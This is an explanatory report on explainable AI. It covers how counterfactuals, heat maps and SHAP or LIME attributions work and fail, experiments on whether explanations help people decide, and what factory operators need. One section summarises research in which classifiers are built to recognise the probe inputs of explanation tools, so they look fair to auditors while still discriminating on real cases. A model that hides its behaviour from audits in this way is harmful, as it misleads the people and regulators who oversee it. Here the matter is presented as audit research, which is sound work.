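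If the four kinds of toy applicant are equally common, the average score is 0.2 without missed payments and 0.6 with them. Half of the applicants with missed payments score 0.4 and get the loan, but a manager who sees only this chart could reasonably conclude that missed payments lead to refusal, since the average of 0.6 is above the limit. The individual lines would show both outcomes, because one rises from 0.1 to 0.4 and the other from 0.3 to 0.8. With thousands of applicants, though, the lines overlap too much to read.

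### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation names a change in the inputs that would have changed the outcome. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of someone who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 but would have been offered it with an income of £45,000. They wanted to give people something to act on without explaining how the model works internally, and had EU data protection law in mind.

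The method keeps the model fixed and searches for an altered applicant x′ who gets the desired output y′ and is as similar as possible to the real applicant *x*. It looks for the x′ that minimises

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first part is large if the altered applicant misses the target, and the second if they are very different from the real one. The software increases λ until the output is close enough to the target. To measure the difference, Wachter and colleagues suggest

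d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is how far feature *k* typically is from its median. Suppose this is £10,000 for income and £2,000 for savings. An extra £15,000 of income would then count as 1.5, and an extra £4,000 of savings as 2. If either would secure the loan, the method would choose the income, even though most people would find it easier to save £4,000.

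The toy applicant has two equally short counterfactuals. She would score 0.3 without the missed payments and 0.4 without the low income, so either change would get her the loan. Both statements are true, but if she receives only the first, she might think her income doesn't matter, and she cannot undo payments she has already missed. Sending both would be better. Wachter and colleagues also favour giving people several varied counterfactuals, chosen partly by what those people can change.

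Their experiments show how much the results depend on the measure of distance. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race (recorded as 0 for white and 1 for black). They then searched for changes that would give each student an average prediction. The first search produced meaningless values for race, such as −0.4. When they allowed only 0 or 1, the search returned an earlier grade average of 8.4 for one student, on a scale that normally ends at about 4. After they adjusted the distance for how much each feature varies, the results made sense. One student would have needed to score 33.5 instead of 28 on the exam and to be white.

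That counterfactual is evidence that the network treated the student differently because of race. But a counterfactual that leaves out race doesn't show that the network ignored it, because each counterfactual describes only one way to change the outcome. In the same experiment, the counterfactuals for white students did not mention race, although the network clearly used it. A lender therefore cannot show that its model ignores ethnicity by producing many letters that never mention it.

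### Heat maps and similar past cases

For images, the usual explanation is a heat map, also called a saliency map, as in the Oregon State experiment. It shows the original picture with bright patches over the parts that mattered most. The simplest version uses the gradient, which is how much the output would change if each pixel changed very slightly. Several methods try to produce a cleaner map. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients as the picture gradually changes from a blank one into the real one. Guided backpropagation discards negative signals as they pass back through the network. Grad-CAM uses one of the network's later layers and produces broad patches instead of fine detail.

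A heat map shows where in an image a network responded, but not what it responded to there. If the map highlights the bearing in a thermal image of a motor, the network might have responded to the heat, the shape of the housing or a reflection on the metal. The map also does not show how the network combined the highlighted areas to produce its warning.

Another approach is to show the past cases most similar to the new one, along with what happened in them. The technician might see three earlier machines with the same vibration pattern and photos of their worn bearings, and could judge the comparison without knowing any AI. The loan officer in the toy example could see past borrowers with both a low income and missed payments. If the model's scores are accurate as probabilities, about eight in ten of those borrowers defaulted.

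These cases are real, but they may have had little effect on the output. The software can measure similarity differently from the model, so two borrowers might look alike to an officer because they live in the same street, even though the model doesn't use addresses. The lender's examples would also get steadily older, because the people it refuses never add new ones.

### Heat maps from a network that knows nothing

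In the late 2010s, researchers began to test whether explanations matched the models. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) is based on the idea that if a heat map shows what a network has learned, the map should change when the network loses that learning.

In one test, researchers replaced the numbers an image network had learned with random ones, starting with the layers nearest the output and working back until none of the training was left. They compared the heat maps at each stage. In the other test, they shuffled the labels on the training images, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7, and trained a new network on them. It memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels but could only guess on new images.

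The gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed substantially as the network was randomized. Guided backpropagation and a variant that combines it with Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed almost the same even when the whole network was random. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. Which pixels counted for or against the output changed almost at once, but a person could still make out the bird in the map after much of the network had been randomized.

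Adebayo and colleagues also ran the pictures through an edge detector, a standard tool that traces outlines and involves no training. Its images looked strikingly like some of the heat maps. A heat map can therefore seem convincing simply because it outlines the object, such as a bird, that a person expects the network to use.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) challenged the test with experiments on images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the right answer. Guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object, and its map looked different from that of a random network. The original test's outcome therefore depended partly on the task. When a picture shows a single bird in the middle, a trained and an untrained network have much the same outline to highlight. This is a fair defence of the method, but it doesn't help users much, because they typically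 have a single picture and no way of knowing whether its map reflects what the network learned.

### Explanations made to mislead

The sanity checks looked for unintentional failures, while *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) examined whether a company could deliberately hide discrimination from someone using these methods to inspect its model. LIME and SHAP both test a model on altered cases, which often look different from real ones. A model that can tell them apart could discriminate in real cases while giving unbiased results on the altered ones.

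The researchers built such models for three datasets. The underlying model used only race for records of 6,172 defendants from Florida, the share of white residents for data about communities and crime, and gender for 1,000 German loan applications. The researchers then counted how often an irrelevant feature replaced the real one as the most important in the explanation.

| Data | LIME fooled | SHAP fooled |
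|---|---|---|
| Florida defendants | 100% | 84% |
| Communities and crime | 100% | 100% |
| German loans | 91% | 85% |

The models built to fool LIME still made the same discriminatory decisions in every real case. Those built to fool SHAP did so in 75% to 91% of cases, so the deception changed some of their decisions. SHAP was also harder to fool when the disguise used two irrelevant features. The success rate then fell to 67% for the defendants and 71% for the communities. Slack and colleagues attribute this to SHAP's requirement that contributions add up, which tends to spread them over several features.

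More recently, *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) showed that a company can alter an explanation without changing its model, by changing how the explanation describes people. In the paper's example, a lender wrongly refuses Ann, who is 30, and SHAP gives her age as an important reason. The lender then runs SHAP again with ages in two groups, under 50 and 50 or over. Her age now seems to matter much less, because being 30 is unusual among the lender's customers but being under 50 is common.

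In tests on US census data, this kind of grouping moved age by as many as 20 places in the ranking of features by importance. When age had ranked first, it often fell three to five places. Putting white and black people, or white and Asian people, into one category could reduce the apparent importance of race to almost nothing. Analysts often group ages and categories for good reasons, so this manipulation is hard to distinguish from ordinary work.

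*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026), a survey of more than 300 publications, concludes that post-hoc methods cannot certify that a model reasons fairly. The claim is strong but consistent with these experiments. An explanation that names race is good evidence of a problem, but the omission of race is very weak evidence that the model is fair. A regulator would learn more from auditing the model on thousands of old applications.

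### When two methods disagree

Two explanation methods can give different reasons for the same output, even when no one is trying to mislead. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One data scientist described a loan refusal where bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

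The researchers then compared six methods on four sets of data. They measured, for example, what share of the top features two explanations had in common, and whether the shared features were in the same position. The results varied widely:

- For a neural network trained on seven facts about defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for at least some people.
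- For news articles, where each word is a feature, most pairs agreed on the position of fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words.
- For photos divided into patches, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 means identical order and 0 means no relation).
- For single pixels, integrated gradients and another gradient method had a correlation of 0.001.

Some of the agreement between methods is unavoidable when a model has few features. With seven features, any two lists of the top five must share at least three, an overlap of 60%. A loan officer who gets similar lists from two methods should first check how many features the model has.

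In another study, about two dozen researchers and practitioners looked at pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know what to do. They chose the explanation from the SHAP method in two-thirds of the disagreements that involved it.

LIME and SHAP can disagree without either being wrong. For the toy refusal, LIME can give low income a weight of 0.4 while SHAP gives it 0, and both calculations are correct because the methods measure different things. Neither chart includes a description of what it measures.

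### What an attribution cannot reveal

If the refused applicant's income were no longer low, her score would fall from 0.8 to 0.4 and she would get the loan. But if she read that low income contributed 0 to her score, as in the second row of the SHAP table, she could naturally conclude that earning more would not help.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this kind of mistake is general. Their theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if the features' contributions add up to the difference between the model's output and the average output for the reference. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate effects, each feature's contribution depends only on that feature's own effect. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions.

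An explanation that satisfies completeness can fail to show how a small change in a feature would affect the prediction. For example, two models use only income to predict risk, and both give a risk of 0.6 to an applicant who earns £30,000 and 0.2 to a reference customer who earns £50,000. Completeness requires the features' contributions to add up to the difference between these predictions, so income must contribute 0.4 in both models. In the first model, risk falls steadily as income rises. In the second, it rises between £28,000 and £32,000 before it falls. A small pay rise would therefore lower the applicant's risk in the first model and raise it in the second, but the explanation is the same for both.

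The theorem concerns someone who uses only the attribution to decide between two possibilities, such as whether raising a feature will increase or reduce the output. Specificity is the chance of being right when the first possibility is true, and sensitivity is the chance when the second is true, both for the least favourable model. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss does just as well, since it achieves 0.5 for each. Someone who is right 90% of the time in one situation can be right at most 10% of the time in the other. The result applies to models that can behave differently near the applicant than far away, as neural networks usually can, but not to a simple weighted sum.

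This result describes the worst case, and explanations might be more accurate for real models. Bilodeau and colleagues so also studied a family of very simple curves, and showed that the sign of the attribution would be wrong at least a quarter of the time on average. They then trained ten neural networks on each of several datasets, moved single features up and down by up to 10% of their range, and compared the real effect with what the explanations implied. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing. LIME and simple gradients could do better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to chance.

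Their remedy is to ask a specific question and run the model again. For example, changing the income and checking the new score shows whether a higher income would help. This takes more computing than reading a chart, and only someone with access to the model can do it.

### Features that overlap

Other results concern features that carry much the same information. Suppose a lender trains a model on both annual income and take-home pay. If the lender trains it twice on the same data, but from different random starts, one model might rely mostly on annual income and the other on take-home pay. The two models would be almost equally accurate.

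Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no ranking of such features can simultaneously be faithful to each model, stay the same when the lender retrains the model, and put every feature in a definite place. A ranking that stays the same after retraining is wrong for one of the two models, so a ranking that is both faithful and stable has to declare a tie. They checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies every step.

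In 68% of 77 public datasets, the ranking of some features was unstable when the model was retrained. When two features are correlated, training may happen to favour one of them. For boosted trees, a popular kind of model made of many small decision trees, the favoured feature should in theory get 1 / (1 − ρ²) times the importance of the other, where ρ is the correlation between them. At a correlation of 0.8, that is about 2.8 times, though experiments suggested a somewhat smaller factor.

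Differences in explanations between versions of a model matter less to a loan applicant than to an operations manager. The applicant wants to know why the model refused her, and an explanation can be true of that model even if the explanation for next year's version would be different. For the manager, a report that "income is the main driver of our lending decisions" may describe only a model trained from one random starting point, rather than the lending business.

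Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the SHAP values of at least 25 separately trained models, which reduced reversals in the ranking to under 1% and ranked twin features as tied. The average is a good summary of what the data support but a poor explanation of a single refusal, because only one of the models made that decision.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) suggests giving one number to a group of related features instead of one to each. The toy applicant's two problems together add 0.7 compared with a customer who has neither. This avoids having to decide how to split the extra 0.2, but the applicant learns less about each problem.

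The same difficulty appears inside language models. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP's results for 116 internal features, patterns of activity that researchers had separated out, with how the output changed when each feature was strengthened or weakened. SHAP's ranking of how much the features mattered had a correlation of only about 0.26 with their measured effects. The correlation was close to zero for whether a feature pushed the output up or down. In the simpler of the two settings tested, reading the weights directly predicted this direction better than SHAP did, with a correlation of 0.41.

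### The case for a narrower question

Defenders of these methods can accept most of this evidence and argue that people have asked the wrong question. Caraker and colleagues themselves write that SHAP correctly computes Shapley values for each model. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the plain gradient reliably shows whether the output responds to a sufficiently small change in a feature. SHAP's table for the toy applicant exactly explains the difference between her score and that of a particular reference customer. The table is misleading if a letter leaves out the reference or if she reads the table as advice.

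Sovrano and colleagues, among others, rate SHAP highly. They compared ten methods and gave SHAP 5 out of 5 for including the features that matter and 5 for leaving out those that do not, while LIME got 2 for each. LIME and the counterfactual method they assessed both got the lowest possible score for stability. But the scores are the researchers' own judgement, reached by revising a draft from ChatGPT, and are only relative to the other methods. They also gave SHAP 4 out of 5 for resisting manipulation, which seems too high given the experiments with defendants and age groups.

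The argument for narrower questions is convincing, but it means whoever provides the explanation must state the question and check the answer.

| Question | Suitable method | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| What would have got me the loan? | Several counterfactuals | Run the model with each change |
| Why is my score higher than a typical customer's? | SHAP, with that customer named | Confirm the reference and the total |
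| Does this feature affect my score? | Change the feature several times | Include large and small changes |
| Which part of the image led to the warning? | A heat map | Cover that part and run the model again |
| Does the model treat groups differently? | Results for many real cases | Compare decisions and errors by group |

Most of these checks involve running the model again, which is easy for the organisation that has it. A lender could give its officers a screen on which they change one input and see the new score. The applicant has to take the explanation on trust unless the lender gives her access to the model or an outsider checks it.

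## Do explanations help non-experts understand and decide better?

Explanations sometimes help, but less reliably than one might expect. They often make people more willing to follow an AI system, and many people like having them. Researchers have found it much harder to show that people decide better with an explanation than with the AI's answer alone.

An explanation can match the model perfectly and still fail, because people may ignore it, misread it or agree with it too readily. Researchers can only detect these problems by testing explanations on people, and their conclusions depend heavily on what they measure.

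### Four measures that can disagree

Most experiments measure one or more of four things, all of which DARPA's programme also measured: how satisfied people are with an explanation, how well they can predict what the system will do, how much they rely on its advice, and how accurate their final decisions are.

These measures can give conflicting results because each depends on something different. A technician might like a chart simply because it looks thorough. A technician could also predict every warning from a bearing monitor and still not notice that a sensor had come loose.

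Even the number of correct decisions can be misleading. Suppose a monitoring system tells technicians whether bearings are worn, and is right in 80 of 100 cases. Explanations increase the share of correct advice the technicians follow from 85% to 95%, but also increase the share of wrong advice they follow from 50% to 80%.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed (out of 80) | 68 | 76 |
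| Wrong advice rejected (out of 20) | 10 | 4 |
| Correct decisions (out of 100) | 78 | 80 |

With explanations, the technicians accept 16 of the monitor's 20 mistakes instead of 10, so overreliance has grown. The vendor could still truthfully advertise that explanations raised accuracy from 78% to 80%, but the factory could also have reached 80% by always accepting the monitor's output.

In general, if *p* is the share of advice that is right, *a* the share of right advice that people follow, and *b* the share of wrong advice that they follow, then

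accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

With a monitor that is right in only 60 of 100 cases, the same change in the technicians' behaviour would reduce their accuracy from 71% to 65%. An experiment that uses a very accurate AI can therefore make an explanation look helpful when it only persuades people to agree with the AI.

If explanations had instead raised *a* to 95% and left *b* at 50%, the technicians would have made 86 correct decisions with the original monitor. Researchers call this complementary performance, because the person and the AI together do better than either alone.

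### Clear models and missed mistakes

A natural idea is to give people a model simple enough to read so they can spot its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. Everyone saw the same apartments, but some people had a model with two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others had one with eight. Some could see the model's formula and others could not.

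People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at predicting the model's output. But they followed the model's estimates no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box, even though the model was more accurate than they were and following it more would have improved their estimates.

The more worrying result involved an unusual apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the formula priced far too high because it added $350,000 per bathroom. People who could see the formula had the information to work this out, yet their estimates stayed closer to the inflated price than those of people who could not see it. The researchers found the same result when they repeated the experiment with 750 new people and prices typical of the whole United States.

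Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers on the screen had distracted people from the apartment. In the third experiment, participants estimated all the prices before they saw the model, and those who could see its formula then corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the first two experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a note pointing out the odd combination of rooms. For them, the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared.

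These results don't refute Rudin's case for readable models, since her examples involve specialists who study a model to find faults in it. The participants here were lay people pricing one apartment after another, and a note about an unusual input was more useful to them than the formula.

### Explanations that persuade

By 2020, several studies had reported that explanations improved people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in nearly all of these studies, the AI was much more accurate than the people and would have done better alone than the people did with its help. In one study, people trying to identify fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time on their own and about 75% of the time with the AI, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time.

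Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks that people and the AI did about equally well. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school entrance test. One group saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, such as 89%. Other groups also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the review or a short written argument for an answer.

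On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence were right 89% of the time, better than either alone. Those who also saw an explanation, in the form of the words behind the recommendation, reached 88%, which is not a significant difference. The results for books and logic questions were similar.

As in the bearing example, the explanations had two opposite effects. For the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most of the AI's mistakes there were obvious to a human reader. Poor software cannot be the only reason for the failure, because explanations written by one of the researchers did not significantly improve accuracy either.

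People liked those handwritten explanations, though. In one version of the beer task, 70% of participants who saw them rated the AI's help as useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. A company relying on a satisfaction survey would have concluded that the explanations worked.

Medical training does not seem to solve the problem. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of studies with clinicians, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. The review reports accuracy of 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant, and because the surgeons went through the three conditions in that order, it might come only from seeing the scans again.

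In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues tested a more dangerous situation, in which the AI model is biased. They asked 457 US clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written case descriptions and chest X-rays. Unaided, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Advice from a deliberately biased model reduced their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Some clinicians also saw heat maps that highlighted irrelevant parts of the X-ray, which could have warned them that the model was flawed. Their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

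### What happens on average

A single experiment may depend on an unusual task, so researchers also pool results in meta-analyses. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published one covering 370 comparisons, mostly involving older kinds of AI. They expressed the results as *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores, where 0.5 is a medium-sized effect. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than people or AI alone, whichever did better (*g* = −0.23). Explanations did not reliably change the second result.

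In *AutoAnalysis*, the same researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) automate this work, using AI agents to find new experiments on generative AI, read them and extract the numbers. The October 2026 run covered 420 papers and found much the same pattern. People working with AI showed a gain of 0.53 over people alone, but a loss of 0.35 against people alone or AI alone, whichever did better.

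This time, explanations did seem to matter, as the gain over people alone was larger in experiments that included AI explanations (p = 0.002). Vaccaro and colleagues call the analysis exploratory, because experiments with explanations may differ from the rest in other ways. The gain over people alone also rises when people simply agree more often with a good AI, as the technicians did. The paper does not report a similar benefit when the comparison is with the person or the AI working alone, whichever does better.

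In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), Berger, Burton and colleagues think that most experiments have not tested explanations fairly. They re-examined the 74 studies behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that participants typically had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice, and were never told whether their answers were correct. Only 10 of the studies included groups that were told.

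When people had explanations but not this feedback, the person and the AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31), but with both explanations and feedback they tended to do better (*g* = 0.30). A person who learns the right answer after each case can work out what an explanation looks like when the AI is wrong.

But the second figure rests on only 24 comparisons, and its margin of error includes zero. None of the studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others. Feedback is also not always enough. Bansal and colleagues told participants after every case whether they had been right, and the explanations still added nothing. If Berger and colleagues are right, technicians who open the machine and see the bearing are more likely to learn from explanations than loan officers, who get no such feedback on the loans they refuse.

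### What people do with a chart

Experiments published in 2026 show in more detail how people read explanations. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 20 students to think aloud while predicting how an AI would label items such as wines. The students saw five facts about each item, such as its alcohol content, and some also saw a chart. Feature attribution charts used bars to show how strongly each fact counted for or against a label. The other kind of chart showed how important each fact was, but not whether it counted for or against the label.

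Everyone with the first chart ended up roughly adding up the bars and paying most attention to the longest. People with the second chart had to improvise. Some recalled earlier wines with similar values for the important facts, and others guessed which way each bar pointed. A few looked only at the pattern of the bars. One of them decided that a wine was "type 1" whenever vinegar taint mattered more than alcohol. This is a mistake, because a fact's importance depends on its value. Other students became confused and stopped using the chart.

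The researchers then tested 335 people online and worked out which strategy best matched each person's answers. When the screen showed the importance chart, between 22% and 35% of sessions best matched a strategy that ignored it. About 14% of participants seemed to guess at random. These figures probably make the charts look more effective than they are, because the researchers had already excluded another 165 people who failed questions about how the screen worked.

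People with the attribution chart predicted the model's output most accurately, but they may not have understood the model better, because the bars largely add up to the output and people can read off the answer. People who had practised with either chart also predicted more accurately after it was taken away than people who had never seen one, which is better evidence of understanding.

Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, found no such lasting benefit for counterfactuals. They tested a new kind that gives a range instead of a single value. An ordinary counterfactual might state that the AI would value a house at €50,000 less if its living area were 95 square metres. The new kind would replace the 95 with a range, such as 90 to 100.

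In one experiment, 236 people estimated house prices with an AI's help. Those who saw ranges came significantly closer to the true price than those who had no explanation. People who saw single-value counterfactuals or SHAP scores did not. When participants later had to predict the AI's valuation without an explanation, no group did better than the others.

The differences between the three kinds of explanation were not significant, so the paper goes too far in describing ranges as clearly superior. People who had seen ranges also chose more often to let the AI estimate the price for them. This was probably sensible on average, since participants tended to make larger errors on their own. But the researchers did not vary the AI's accuracy, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have relied as much on a bad AI. The effect disappeared when some facts about the house were hidden.

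### Feeling able to predict

People can be wrong about how well they understand a system. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) developed a questionnaire to measure how predictable a system seems, with statements such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give." They then compared people's answers with how well those people could actually predict the system.

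Schuff and colleagues gave 200 participants a system that labelled sentences, many of them about restaurants, as positive or negative. Some participants saw each word's influence as a coloured highlight, and others saw it in a bar chart. Those with highlights felt better able to predict the system than those with bar charts, but neither format made their predictions more accurate. Schuff and colleagues note that this fits a recent meta-analysis by Haag, which found no significant difference between types of explanation in how much they improved people's performance.

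When the researchers made the system partly random, people's predictions got worse, but they did not feel it had become less predictable. People who trusted the system more tended to predict it less accurately. A manager who asked staff whether they understood the system would have missed both problems.

Novices may be more easily satisfied with AI explanations than experts are. In *Explaining AI Without Code* (Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues, 2026), ten novices and ten machine learning experts tried a tool that lets people train and explain models without programming. The tool offered SHAP, partial dependence plots, and a chart of how much accuracy drops when one feature's values are shuffled. At least 80% of participants completed each task. The novices tended to rate the explanations more highly, while the experts were more likely to complain that the explanations lacked detail.

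With only 20 people, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.082). Abarca and colleagues also credit explanations with improving people's confidence and sense of predictability, but every participant had explanations, so there was no comparison group. The study does show that beginners can operate such a tool and will probably be happy with it, but it did not test whether they would notice a faulty model.

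### Why people accept wrong advice

One cause is that checking the AI's answer takes effort. To find out whether an AI has judged a review correctly, a participant has to read the review, which is the task the AI was supposed to help with. Highlighted words do not make this much quicker, so participants are tempted to glance at them and agree. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2024) argues that explanations help people make better decisions only if they make the AI's answer easier to verify.

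*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) reports five experiments on how effort affects people's reliance on AI. In them, 731 people looked for the way out of a maze with an AI's advice. Checking a route already drawn through a large maze is much easier than finding one. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was difficult and the explanation was easy to check. They helped less when people could easily solve the maze themselves or when the explanation was hard to follow. Paying people more for correct answers also affected how much they relied on the AI.

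This account explains the other results well. If an explanation mentions a temperature reading, a technician can quickly check it with a thermometer. Checking a long list of feature scores would take longer than inspecting the bearing itself.

Another cause is the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand how something works until they have to explain it. Schuff and colleagues suspect that this illusion explains why their participants did not notice the randomness. Anyone can tell that "I like it!" is positive, so people may have mistaken their own understanding of the sentence for an understanding of the system. In an earlier experiment with made-up shapes, where people had no such knowledge, they judged predictability more realistically. If this is right, the illusion may be strongest among people who know the subject well, such as experienced loan officers.

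People can also trust numbers more than they should. *The Who in XAI* (2024), by Ehsan and colleagues, found this among people with and without a background in AI, for different reasons. Those without a background tended to take numbers as a sign of intelligence even when they could not interpret them, while those with one assumed that the numbers would be useful for finding faults. A SHAP chart that gives low income a contribution of 0.3 may therefore impress an officer who does not know what the customer is being compared with.

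### Where explanations help

Explanations seem to work best when they give people useful information they would not easily have found on their own. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analysed an experiment in which people had to recognise deceptive text, a task most people find very hard. All three kinds of explanation reliably improved their decisions. For this experiment and another on the tone of texts, the paper also estimated how much someone could gain by using the explanations perfectly to get more out of the text. Compared with seeing only the AI's prediction, the potential gain was roughly 10% in one experiment and 15% in the other. Participants did not achieve all of it.

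Similar past cases are another promising kind of explanation. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) describes a study by Chen and colleagues in which people saw either such cases or the features that had influenced the AI. Only the similar cases improved people's overall performance. On one of the two tasks, people who saw the influential features ranked below those who had no AI advice. A non-expert can judge whether two cases are alike without knowing what a feature's influence means.

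Explanations can also teach people about a subject, although the effect may be small. In another study that Kenny and colleagues describe, participants learned to make predictions about blood alcohol levels. Afterwards, those who learned from counterfactuals were right 63.6% of the time, compared with 61.4% for those who learned from causal explanations and 59.0% for those who received neither.

### Making people think first

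If people accept wrong advice because agreeing is easy, one remedy is to make it harder to agree without thinking, which psychologists call cognitive forcing. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues asked 199 people to make meals healthier by replacing an ingredient, with advice from a simulated AI. Some saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Others had to wait for the advice, click to see it, or make their own choice first, which they could then change.

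These measures reduced overreliance more than an explanation alone, but people rated the most effective versions worst. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy thinking hard, so the measures may do least for those most inclined to accept whatever the AI suggests. Deciding first also takes longer, which may be acceptable when assessing a loan but not when responding to an alarm.

A more drastic remedy is to leave out the recommendation. *Increasing the Value of XAI for Users* describes a nutrition experiment in which some participants saw only the AI's explanation and had to draw their own conclusions. They made better decisions and learned more about nutrition than people who saw the recommendation, with or without an explanation. The method would not suit every job, because a person who cannot interpret the explanation is left with no advice.

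*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes evaluative AI, in which the user considers the possible answers and the system supplies evidence for and against each one, rather than recommending an answer and defending it. For example, a technician who suspects a worn bearing would see that the vibration supports this but the temperature does not, and could then ask for the evidence on a loose mounting. The technician therefore has no recommendation to accept automatically.

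Miller's paper proposes the idea but does not test it on users. Bansal and colleagues had already tested a partly similar approach, highlighting the words that supported the AI's second choice as well as its first. When the AI was unsure, people who saw both sides agreed with it less often, but their decisions were not significantly better overall, because people who doubt a recommendation still have to find the right answer themselves. Showing the second side only when the AI's confidence was low did not significantly improve decisions either. In both versions the AI still made a recommendation, so these results are only weak evidence against Miller's proposal.

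### Can AI models stand in for people?

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers have started to ask whether AI models could replace the human participants. Kenny and colleagues gave 14 models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Qwen, tasks adapted from five earlier studies with people and had them answer as if they were participants. The researchers checked only whether the models ranked the explanations in the same order as people did; they did not expect the scores to match.

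The average rank correlation across all models and studies was 0.65, and every model's overall average was positive. Agreement was highest (0.76) for how strongly different explanations made people want to see a recommended film. It was lowest (0.51) for how willing people were to follow various plans after a loan refusal.

These figures are less impressive than they look, because three of the five studies compared only three conditions. Three of the six possible orders of three conditions have a correlation of at least 0.5 with the correct order, so a model that ranked the conditions at random would score 0.5 or more half the time. There were also clear failures. In a study where health professionals had used explanations to improve a model, two of the Claude models scored −0.5. In a text classification task, the AI models were already so accurate that explanations could do little to help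 them.

A larger concern is that explanations often fail because people are busy, tired or overconfident, and an AI model may not share these weaknesses. The model processes the whole chart every time, but many people in the *CoAX* experiment seem to have ignored their charts.

Bin Rawshan and colleagues try to deal with this by building human weaknesses into their simulated participants. These forget earlier cases, look at only a few features and use strategies that the researchers had seen in real people. The simulations reproduced the average results of the human experiment almost exactly, which was partly to be expected because the researchers had fitted them to the same people's answers.

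They then used the simulations to explore questions that would be expensive to test with people. For example, without a chart, the simulated participants found it harder to predict the AI's output as the number of features grew, but an attribution chart more than made up for this. The researchers treat such results as hypotheses for experiments with people. DARPA's psychology team had once hoped to build a program that could predict how well an explanation would work. The simulations are a step towards that, but so far they cover only the task of predicting an AI's output from a small table of facts.

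Kenny and colleagues likewise recommend using AI participants in addition to human ones, for instance to choose which explanations to test on people first. A company with twenty designs for a warning screen could use AI participants to narrow them down to three or four. It would then have to test those designs on technicians, include some wrong warnings, and count how many of the wrong ones the technicians accept.

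## What do operators and operations managers need from an explanation?

An operator needs an explanation that helps with the alarm or recommendation on the screen. An operations manager needs to know when staff should use the system, when they may overrule it and whether its performance is getting worse. The manager also needs a record of what happened in case something goes wrong.

### One alarm, two jobs

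Imagine a factory with 250 electric motors, where a model checks each motor weekly for a worn bearing, using vibration and temperature readings. At two in the morning, the model raises an alarm for the motor that drives a conveyor. The night-shift technician can stop the conveyor and replace the bearing, which costs £2,000, or leave the conveyor running. If the bearing is worn and fails, the damage and the longer stoppage cost £20,000.

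A message that vibration at one end of the motor has doubled since Monday, at the same speed and load, is more useful to the technician than a chart showing that vibration contributed 0.4 to the alarm and temperature 0.2. The chart would not help the technician decide, but the technician can check the message by using a portable meter to see whether the vibration is real and looking at the sensor to see whether it has come loose. The technician also needs to know how long the decision can wait.

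The manager's part starts long before the alarm. If a worn bearing is certain to fail unless someone replaces it, stopping is cheaper on average whenever

p × £20,000 > £2,000

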